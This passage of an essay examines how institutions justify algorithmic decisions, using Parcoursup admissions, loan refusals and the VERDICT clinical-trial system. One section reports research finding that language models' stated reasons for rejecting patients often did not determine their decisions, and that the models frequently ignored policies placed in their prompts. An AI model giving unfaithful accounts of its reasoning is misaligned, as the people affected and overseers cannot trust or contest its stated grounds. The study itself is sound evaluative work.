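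Tajouri and colleagues conclude that the French system fails on all four models. The technical help focuses on how the platform works, while applicants want advice about which courses to list. The ministry maintains that Parcoursup complies with the law, which rejected applicants mostly don't dispute. They believe a good student deserves a place on the course of their choice, and the system's legality doesn't affect that belief. Standard letters leave families feeling that nobody valued their child, and they have hardly any opportunity for a real discussion.

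Allouch and Espagno-Abadie interviewed 80 people, half of them applicants and parents, and read 150 complaints to France's public ombudsman. Most of the families were middle or upper class, and the study deliberately focused on people who had complained. It is good evidence of what dissatisfied applicants object to, but not of how many rejected applicants would accept a better answer. In a 2019 survey that Tajouri and colleagues cite, 27 per cent of students called Parcoursup unfair. Even the complainants largely accepted selection and distrusted the people using the algorithm more than the algorithm itself. Only 9 of the 150 complaints were about technical faults.

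### Two complaints about merit

A course with 300 places cannot admit all 2,000 good students who want it, even if people believe that every good student deserves the course of their choice. Allouch and Espagno-Abadie observe that many parents don't realise that the system ranks candidates against each other and does not reward good marks as such. A university administrator described a typical appeal to them, from a psychology student with an average of 15 out of 20 who was refused for "insufficient level". The student's marks were good, but other candidates had better ones. The letter made the misunderstanding worse by giving the student's level as the reason instead of the competition. "We had 300 places and 300 stronger candidates" would have been more accurate and easier to defend.

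Other applicants compare themselves with their schoolmates. One complaint about a medical course included a spreadsheet of the applicant's marks over several years next to those of a classmate. Both Parcoursup and the Paris education authority told another applicant, M. Nil, that the algorithm alone was responsible for his rejections. He couldn't accept this, because pupils from his school with lower science marks had won places, and he suspected discrimination. Pointing to the number of places doesn't answer this complaint. He needed to know why the committee had ranked the others above him, which is a causal question, and whether its reasons were good.

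Tajouri and colleagues think the communicative model is the most promising, because the university could find out through discussion which of these complaints it has to answer. Nobody has tested this on Parcoursup. A department with 1,000 appeals would need about 330 hours to give each applicant 20 minutes, and staff say that committees don't change their minds without new information. A discussion that could never change the result might still help applicants understand it, but would give them little reason to argue.

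### What people want to know, and what satisfies them

In *Start Using Justifications When Explaining AI Systems to Decision Subjects*, Kolářová and Schmude (2026) expect justifications to help more widely. They argue that people see an automated system as carrying out the intentions of the institution behind it, and so want to know whether its decision was right as well as how it was made. Knowing the institution's goals could help people decide whether to accept or contest the decision, and having to state those goals could make the institution more accountable. Kolářová and Schmude think a justification should set out the norms behind the system, present more than one side, invite challenge and suit the relationship between the institution and the reader.

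Their examples concern a system that Austria's employment agency planned to use to rate jobseekers' chances of finding work. The country's data protection authority banned it in August 2020, but a court overturned the ban that December. One sheet gives arguments for and against the view that wrong ratings could harm people. Another lists the ethical principles that the institution said had guided the system. By the definitions used here, the second sheet is mostly an explanation, since it describes what the designers had in mind. Kolářová and Schmude suggest adding a sheet on whether the system met those principles in practice, which would come closer to a justification.

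A French version of the first sheet might say that selecting students by their school records should help more of them succeed, which was one aim of the 2018 law. It would also have to include Courbon and Gumbs's finding that failure rates have not improved since the law. Étienne could then challenge the system by its own standard, which he can't do if he is told only that it is legal.

*Explainable AI as evidence of fair decisions* (2023) proposes that people value explanations as evidence that a decision was fair. The paper recommends two kinds of counterfactual. One identifies something within the applicant's control that would have changed the result, such as "with an average one point higher, you would have had a place". The other shows that something irrelevant would not have changed it, such as that the same record under a woman's name would have had the same rank. Both are causal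 explanations, so on this view people ask for causes to judge whether the decision was justified. The second kind would have been more useful to M. Nil than being told that the algorithm was responsible.

Control alone is a poor test of fairness, though. Étienne could have joined a chess club, but if doing so would have got him into the law course, the university would still need to explain why chess matters to lawyers. The paper mentions relevance to the task as an alternative test, but a university would need to apply both.

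The experimental support is thin, and Kolářová and Schmude call their own psychological claim speculative. They cite an experiment on credit decisions by Lu and colleagues (2021), in which people were less satisfied with an easily understandable decision tree than with explanations that did not reveal how the model worked. The paper does not give the size of this difference or the number of participants. It also cites two studies from 2018 in which people's judgements of fairness depended on whether a factor was voluntary and relevant, but varied a great deal. None of these experiments compared a justification with a causal explanation of the same refusal. Kolářová and Schmude describe the design of justifications as largely unexplored, and leave the effect of justifications on whether people contest decisions to future research.

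In one encouraging study, Lee and colleagues (2019) let the people affected by a food donation system help decide how it should weigh factors such as income and travel time. Taking part made people more willing to accept decisions that sent food elsewhere. But they had helped choose the rule, so the result doesn't show that a justification would have satisfied someone who had no say.

An older experiment shows that a reason may not need to contain much. In 1978 the psychologists Ellen Langer, Arthur Blank and Benzion Chanowitz reported how 120 people at a photocopier responded when someone asked them to let her go first.

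| Reason given | Agreed to a small request | Agreed to a large request |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 60% | 24% |
| "I have to make copies" | 93% | 24% |
| "I'm in a rush" | 94% | 42% |

The second reason is empty, because everyone at a photocopier has to make copies. Yet it worked as well as the real one for small requests, though for large requests it worked no better than giving no reason. Suppose someone was equally likely to have heard either reason. If she agreed to a small request, the probability that she heard the real one rises from 50 to only 50.3 per cent. If she agreed to a large request, it rises to 64 per cent. These figures don't transfer to Parcoursup, because the groups were small and losing a university place matters far more than waiting for a photocopier. But they show why an institution can't prove that its reasons are good by pointing out that people accepted them.

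### Whether agreement makes a refusal justified

People can also reject a good justification. APB's lotteries treated equally good candidates equally, which is a respectable reason for drawing lots, but most respondents to a 2017 poll thought the lotteries unfair, according to Mizzi in *Parcoursup, un dispositif contesté*. A ranking looks more like a reward for merit, even if the committee separates two candidates by a hundredth of a mark, which is almost no evidence about either of them. But losing a lottery would not have given Étienne any reason to think that someone had judged his merit and found it insufficient.

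Tajouri and colleagues sometimes write as if a justification had to win agreement to count as one. They want decisions to be "justified in the eyes of their recipients", and they take from Perelman the idea that an argument succeeds by winning over its audience. Taken literally, this would mean that the same refusal could be justified for Étienne but not for his mother, and that a university could make its decisions better justified by hiring someone to write more persuasive letters.

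Tajouri and colleagues need a stricter standard than agreement, as their own example of a dishonest employer shows. The employer rejects everyone who lives outside a wealthy district and says that it wants to support the local economy. The researchers warn that this reason may hide discrimination. If the rejected applicants' agreement were enough to justify the decision, the employer would only have to get them to believe the reason.

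They also write that a justification succeeds when people can endorse its reasons "through reasoned deliberation", even if the decision goes against them. This is a better standard and closer to Habermas, for whom agreement counts when it comes from an impartial discussion in which the best argument wins. Perelman, too, distinguished persuading a particular audience from convincing every reasonable person. But if Étienne would agree after an impartial discussion because the reasons are good, the reasons justify the refusal, and his agreement is only a sign that they do.

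Agreement can help justify a rule when several rules are defensible. Merit alone does not determine whether a committee should use raw marks or marks relative to the class. If pupils, teachers and universities chose between them together before anyone applied, their agreement would be a reason to follow the chosen rule, much as it was for the people who helped design the food donation system. That reason would still hold if Étienne objected after he was rejected, although he could still show that the committee had broken the rule.

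A rejected applicant's reaction would still be useful evidence. If she knows the facts and accepts the reasons, that supports them more strongly than acceptance by someone who got a place, because she would have liked them to be wrong. An applicant's refusal to accept the reasons can also be informative, even though disappointed people have a motive to object. M. Nil refused to believe that the algorithm alone had turned him down, and he was right, because committees had drawn up the lists that determined the order of its offers.

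## Two systems built to justify decisions, Algocate and VERDICT

M. Nil had no way to argue that the committees had ranked him wrongly. He would have needed to know the norms they were supposed to follow, and someone would have had to test his argument against those norms. Clément Henin, a French civil servant doing a doctorate on explaining algorithms, and Daniel Le Métayer, one of his supervisors, designed a program called Algocate for such disputes. They published it in *A Framework to Contest and Justify Algorithmic Decisions* (2021).

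Algocate lets people contest a decision by appealing to norms, and produces evidence both for and against the decision. Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026), in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*, call the idea sound but hard to implement, because it needs a complete statement of the institution's norms in formal logic and a ranking of arguments by strength.

The refused loan applicant's case shows what those two ingredients do. She earns 900 euros a month and has a stable job and two recent defaults. Suppose the bank has written down three norms, the strongest first (they are invented, and so is the way they interact):

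1. Ignore a default caused by illness if the borrower has paid on time since.
2. Refuse anyone with two or more recent defaults.
3. Lend to anyone with a stable job if repayments would take less than a fifth of their income.

Her repayments would be 150 euros a month, a sixth of her income, so she can cite the third norm in her challenge. The bank can cite the second, which is stronger, and the refusal stands. Another applicant with the same job, income and defaults was ill when he defaulted and has paid everything since. The first norm cancels his defaults, so the second no longer applies and the third supports lending to him. The bank then has to give him the loan or admit that it doesn't follow its own written norms.

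None of this includes the score of 0.8 that led to the refusal, so a bank can win the argument without showing that its norms produced the decision.

The ordering is also harder to write than the example suggests. A bank with 30 norms has 435 pairs that might conflict. A single ranked list could settle them all, but it would often be too crude, since illness might excuse a missed payment on a phone contract but not on a mortgage. And if the bank leaves a norm out, an applicant with a good argument may lose because the program has no way to represent that argument.

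### Settling disputes one claim at a time

*Contesting Black-Box AI Decisions* (Dignum, Michael and colleagues, 2025) proposes a formal dialogue in which neither side has to defend everything at the start. The bank begins by asserting that it should refuse the loan. This is the weakest kind of argument, and the applicant can dispute it by asserting the opposite, which amounts to asking why. The bank then answers that she has two recent defaults.

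She can deny that she has two defaults, and the bank must then point to the records its system used. Records are normally the strongest kind of argument, but she can still dispute them, for instance by showing that one default belongs to someone with the same name. She can instead accept the facts and offer a stronger argument for the loan, such as a policy on illness. Whoever runs out of sufficiently strong arguments loses, so her appeal succeeds if the bank runs out first.

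Dignum and colleagues allow a wide range of arguments. A loan applicant can object that a decision is unfair, that people in the same income bracket have recently got loans, or that the bank counted her adult children as dependants. She can also dispute the bank's choice of norm as well as how the bank applied it.

In one of their examples, a bank takes an applicant's age into account when refusing him a loan. To justify the refusal, the bank has to show that it follows from a permissible policy, such as requiring borrowers to finish repaying before they retire. The refusal follows from that policy if he is 60, expects to retire at 67 and wants a ten-year loan. He learns that a six-year loan would meet the condition, and he can still argue that the policy is unfair to people with good pensions.

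Whether he could win that argument depends on who decides which arguments are stronger. If a bank ranked every appeal to fairness below its own policies, people could object to those policies, but the bank would never have to change one. Dignum and colleagues recognise part of this problem. They say an institution would need a strict list of permitted arguments before a computer could help to arbitrate, and that people should be able to challenge and audit the list.

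They also treat the model and the organisation using it as a black box, so their method works for any system whose inputs and outputs people can observe. The drawback is that a bank can win with a reason that made no difference to the applicant's score.

### Deriving a decision from its reasons

VERDICT, a program that matches patients to clinical trials, avoids this problem by producing the decision and its grounds in the same calculation. Researchers at Stanford, UCLA, Emory and the Mayo Clinic describe it in *Accountable AI with Grounded, Faithful, Consistent, Actionable Rationales* (2026). A language model translates the trial's entry requirements and the patient's record into formal logic. A solver, an ordinary program rather than a language model, then works out whether the patient qualifies.

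Suppose a patient called Ruth wants to join a trial with four requirements.

| Requirement | Ruth's record | Status |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Stage IV cancer | Stage III | Observed |
| Kidney function of at least 60 | 75 | Observed |
| No heart failure | Doesn't mention it | Imputed: no heart failure |
| A certain mutation in the tumour | No test | Unresolved |

The third entry comes from a policy about missing information. Here the policy is to assume that a patient doesn't have a disease her record doesn't mention. The policy has no default for genetic tests, so the fourth entry stays open.

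φ stands for the trial's requirements, and S stands for the three values in Ruth's file that are observed or imputed. The solver checks whether any values for the open entries would make φ and S both true. None would, because Ruth would need to be at stage III and stage IV at once, so she is ineligible.

A second calculation finds what would reverse the result. It holds φ fixed and looks for a solution that drops as few of the values in S as possible. Dropping "stage III" is enough, so Ruth's cancer stage is the *pivotal condition*. The calculation also fills the open entry with the value she would need, which is that the tumour has the mutation, and VERDICT lists this as an assumption. A language model then puts everything into ordinary English. Her doctor would learn that she is ineligible because her cancer is at stage III, that she would qualify at stage IV if the tumour has the mutation,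 and that VERDICT assumed she doesn't have heart failure only because her record doesn't mention it.

Given the trial's protocol, the requirement of stage IV cancer is a reason to turn Ruth away. It also caused the result, because the solver used only the requirements and the values in her file. The institution in Zhou and Joachims's experiment could label Leon first and then search 21 descriptions for one that fitted, but VERDICT's solver doesn't allow anyone to do this. If Nadia's letting agency had used a solver with a rule that rent must not exceed 40 per cent of income, the branch manager's note could have affected her refusal only by changing the rule or the figures it was applied to. The solver doesn't regard any fact as counting in favour of a decision, so the requirements are the system's reasons only in Baum and colleagues' functional sense.

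The calculation of the pivotal conditions gives every change the same weight, so changing a medicine counts as much as becoming ten years younger. If either of two changes would be enough to make Ruth eligible, a single solution will contain only one of them, and it might be the one she can't make.

A lender could not get the same benefit just by adding a solver to its model. From the rule "refuse above 0.6" and a score of 0.8, the solver would derive the refusal and report that a score of 0.6 or less would have reversed it. But it would take the score as a given fact, like Ruth's kidney function. VERDICT suits clinical trials because their organisers have written down who qualifies, whereas nobody has written rules that determine who will repay a loan.

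### Tests of accuracy and consistency

The researchers first tested VERDICT on 552 patient-trial pairs, using synthetic patient records. They compared it with four methods in which a language model reads the documents and makes the decision itself. The table shows the proportion of decisions that matched the reference answers.

| Language model used | VERDICT | Best of the other methods |
| --- | --- | --- |
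| GPT-4.1 | 90.2% | 87.9% |
| GPT-4o | 82.6% | 80.4% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 76.6% | 69.9% |

The gain with GPT-4.1 is about 13 pairs. The reference answers came from a panel of five GPT-5 judges, and a clinician checked some of the answers. On a second set of 363 pairs with official human judgements, VERDICT scored 83.8 per cent with GPT-5-mini, 81.5 with Claude Haiku 4.5 and 69.7 with a small Qwen model. An earlier method that also used a solver scored 73, 70 and 56 per cent. A solver evidently doesn't guarantee good decisions, and the researchers attribute VERDICT's lead to how it separates the trial's requirements, the patient's evidence and the treatment of missing information.

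VERDICT's advantage is much clearer when methods are tested on whether they follow a stated policy. The researchers checked how often two of the language-model methods reached the decision required by an explicit policy on missing information. The methods did so in 63 to 70 per cent of cases without seeing the policy, and in 65 to 68 per cent with the policy in the prompt. Even when the researchers applied the policy to each condition and left only the final decision to the language model, the figure was 71 to 81 per cent. An institution that writes its rules into a prompt therefore can't assume that the model has applied them, and can't honestly present them as the basis of each decision. VERDICT's solver applies the policy every time, provided the earlier steps have sorted the conditions and evidence correctly.

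Another test resembles the one Nadia's agency could have run on her payslip. When a language model rejected a patient, the researchers rewrote the record to remove the reasons the model had given, then asked it again. If those reasons had determined the decision, removing them should have changed it. The decision changed in 65.0 per cent of cases for the best of six set-ups and 26.6 per cent for the worst. Explicitly asking for a list of the changes a patient would need to be accepted raised one method's rate only from 48.9 to 57.7 per cent.

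The test itself may have caused some of these failures, because a clinician who checked a sample found only about 80 per cent of the rewritten records valid. But even if none of the invalid records changed the decision, the best rate among the valid ones would be 65 ÷ 0.8, or about 81 per cent, so the stated reasons would still fail nearly one time in five.

VERDICT's rate is 100 per cent by mathematical proof, but it can't be compared directly with the other methods' rates because the proof starts from requirements and records already in formal logic, while the other methods had to read altered text. If VERDICT has to read the altered record again, its language model can make a new mistake.

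One clinician also compared VERDICT's written rationales with those of two other methods, without knowing which was which. The clinician preferred VERDICT's in 13 of 16 cases against the first method, with three ties, and in 11 of 16 against the second, with two ties and three losses. The first result is slightly worrying because the researchers had chosen the 16 cases so that in four of them only the other method's decision matched the reference answer. With only three ties and no losses, the clinician must have preferred VERDICT's rationale in at least one of those four, despite its apparently wrong decision. The reference answer could itself have been wrong, and a rationale that exposes its assumptions is useful even when its conclusion is mistaken. But a clear derivation can evidently be attractive whether or not the decision is right, and the researchers warn that solver traces may look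 authoritative even when they rest on a subtle error.

### Errors outside the solver

VERDICT's decisions with GPT-5-mini differed from the official judgements in 59 of the 363 pairs, and the researchers traced the cause of each.

| Cause | Cases |
| --- | --- |
| Missing information treated differently from the official judgement | 31 |
| The judges applied a looser standard than strict eligibility | 14 |
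| The language model misread the text when turning it into logic | 10 |
| The requirement was one no medical record could settle | 3 |
| Part of the trial's description was missing | 1 |

Only ten wrong decisions came from misreading, which is impressive, but the rationales may contain more mistakes. In a separate check, 94.3 per cent of the trials' criteria were translated fully correctly. If a trial has 20 criteria and the errors are independent, the chance that all 20 are right is 0.943²⁰, or about 31 per cent. Most of these errors don't change the decision because some other requirement settles it, but a patient could still receive an answer containing a false condition and act on it.

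An irrelevant influence could also get back in through the translation. Nadia's agency could keep the manager's note away from its solver, but if the language model saw the note while reading her file, it might choose the old payslip over the new one. The solver would then derive a refusal from the wrong income. The derivation would be faithful to that figure but would not show how the figure was chosen. VERDICT keeps links to the source text, so a careful reader can find the payslip and correct the entry, but the links would not show whether the note had influenced the model's choice.

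The final step has a similar weakness, because a language model turns the solver's results into a letter in English, and the proof covers only the results.

Many of the 31 disagreements about missing information came from a difference in policy rather than a mistake about the patient. The benchmark had no rule for what to assume when a record doesn't mention something, and VERDICT's policy differed from the one its judges seem to have had in mind. No solver can determine which policy is better. Assuming that Ruth has no heart failure might expose her to a dangerous drug, while assuming that she has it might exclude her from a trial she needs. Patients who rarely see a doctor also have shorter records, so a policy that counts gaps against people would exclude them more often.

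The same applies to the requirements themselves. A trial might exclude people who drive red sports cars, much as the kidney queue penalised Tom. If the car was all that kept a patient out, VERDICT would name it as the pivotal condition. That would be better than a hidden penalty, because the patient would know what to object to. But the derivation would be just as valid as Ruth's, and it would not show that the rule was absurd.

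### Two ways for a decision to be incorrect

Freiesleben and colleagues start from the institution's aims and ask what evidence should make it reverse a decision. For example, a bank might aim to refuse people who will default, and refuse anyone whose chance of default is above 0.6.

- A *normatively correct* decision fits the fact the bank cares about. It lends to the applicant if she would repay and refuses her if she wouldn't.
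- An *epistemically correct* decision fits the true probability for people with her characteristics. It refuses her if more than 60 per cent of them default.
- The actual decision uses the model's estimate and whatever data the bank has about her, either of which may be wrong.

If 80 per cent of people like her default but she is among those who would repay, refusing her is epistemically correct but normatively incorrect. If the model estimated 80 per cent but the true figure is 50, refusing her is epistemically incorrect, even if she would default.

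The term "normatively correct" is misleading for readers interested in justification. Freiesleben and colleagues say that the bank's principles need not be morally justified, and they set aside disputes about those principles. Every decision by a lender with an indefensible aim could be normatively correct. They see this restriction as practical because most disputes never reach a court, and it is easier to hold a bank to principles it already accepts.

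They also show why a causal explanation often fails to win an appeal. Suppose a counterfactual explanation tells the applicant that she would have got the loan with an income of 905 euros instead of 900. She replies that people who are so alike deserve the same decision. If she is right, at least one of the two decisions is wrong, but the wrong one might be the approval at 905 euros. LIME explanations have a similar problem. If LIME indicates that asking for a larger loan improves an applicant's chances, the model is probably wrong about some cases near hers, but not necessarily about hers.

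Freiesleben and colleagues look for better grounds in three places. The first is disagreement among equally good models. Suppose the bank's engineers train 100 models on the same loan records, varying only arbitrary choices such as the random seed, and all predict equally well. Seventy refuse the applicant and 30 accept her. Given what the bank knows about her, only one of these answers is epistemically correct. At least 30 of the models are wrong about her whichever answer that is, so a model picked at random has at least a 30 per cent chance of being wrong.

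The 30 per cent is the chance of error before the bank picks a model. Once a model has refused her, the bank has made no mistake if refusal is the right answer, however many other models would have accepted her. The disagreement does show that her result depended on an arbitrary choice, so she could reasonably complain about how the bank reached its decision without proving that the refusal was wrong.

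The second kind of evidence shows that the institution used false data. Freiesleben and colleagues want people to see the data it used and to try other values in the model. Suppose, as before, that each default adds 0.2 to the applicant's score. If one default belongs to somebody else, her score falls from 0.8 to 0.6, which isn't above the threshold, and she should get the loan. The bank can't easily reject this argument without doubting its own model.

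The third is evidence about something outside the model's inputs. A student wrongly accused of cheating can produce her drafts and handwritten notes. A borrower can describe an illness that the application form had no box for. Such evidence can show that a decision is normatively incorrect even if it was correct given the model's inputs. It is likely to be more conclusive for the student, because her case concerns a past event, while nobody can prove in advance that a loan will be repaid.

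VERDICT's list of assumptions makes false data and missing evidence easier to find. Ruth's doctor can see that the program assumed she had no heart failure, correct the entry if it is wrong, and run the solver again. The loan applicant would first have to find out which facts the bank had used.

### Which approach supplies what

The four approaches have different strengths, and only one of them secures the link between a stated norm and the decision.

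| Approach | A norm | Evidence that the case meets it | Evidence that it produced the decision | A way to dispute the norm |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Algocate | Yes, in formal logic | Yes, for and against | Not from the norms alone | By citing a stronger norm |
| Dignum and colleagues | Yes, from policy or law | Yes, if someone asks | No, the system is a black box | Yes, by appeal to values or a better norm |
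| VERDICT | Yes, the trial's requirements and policies | Yes, with its source | Yes, once the text is in logic | No, but it reveals the norm |
| Freiesleben and colleagues | The institution's own aim and threshold | Yes, including evidence that the decision misses it | Partly, by trying other inputs | No, they set this aside |

A university could combine some of these approaches if its admission rules were complete enough for a solver. It could derive each decision as VERDICT does, let applicants correct the facts, and handle objections to the rules through a dialogue of the kind Dignum and colleagues propose. A lender can't do this if its model contains no such rules. For opaque models, *All you need is…. justification* (Muralidharan and Savulescu, 2026) defends justifiable AI, which requires only an argument that the decision is correct.

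None of the four leaves the final judgement to the person affected. *Algorithmic Accountability and Public Reason* holds that an accountable institution owes people a justification and may face a sanction if they find it inadequate. An ordering of arguments or a solver can show that a refusal follows from the rules, but someone else has to be able to reject the rules. Dignum and colleagues come closest, because they want institutions to answer to a forum with the authority to question them and pass judgement.

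If the loan applicant questioned the threshold, a solver would report that the limit was 0.6, and Freiesleben and colleagues would treat that limit as the bank's choice. A dialogue would at least let her argue for a higher one. If she won and the bank raised the threshold to 0.85, everyone else scoring between 0.6 and 0.85 would have the same claim to a loan. The design publicity that Loi and colleagues recommend would let all of them make that argument, including those the bank had not yet refused.
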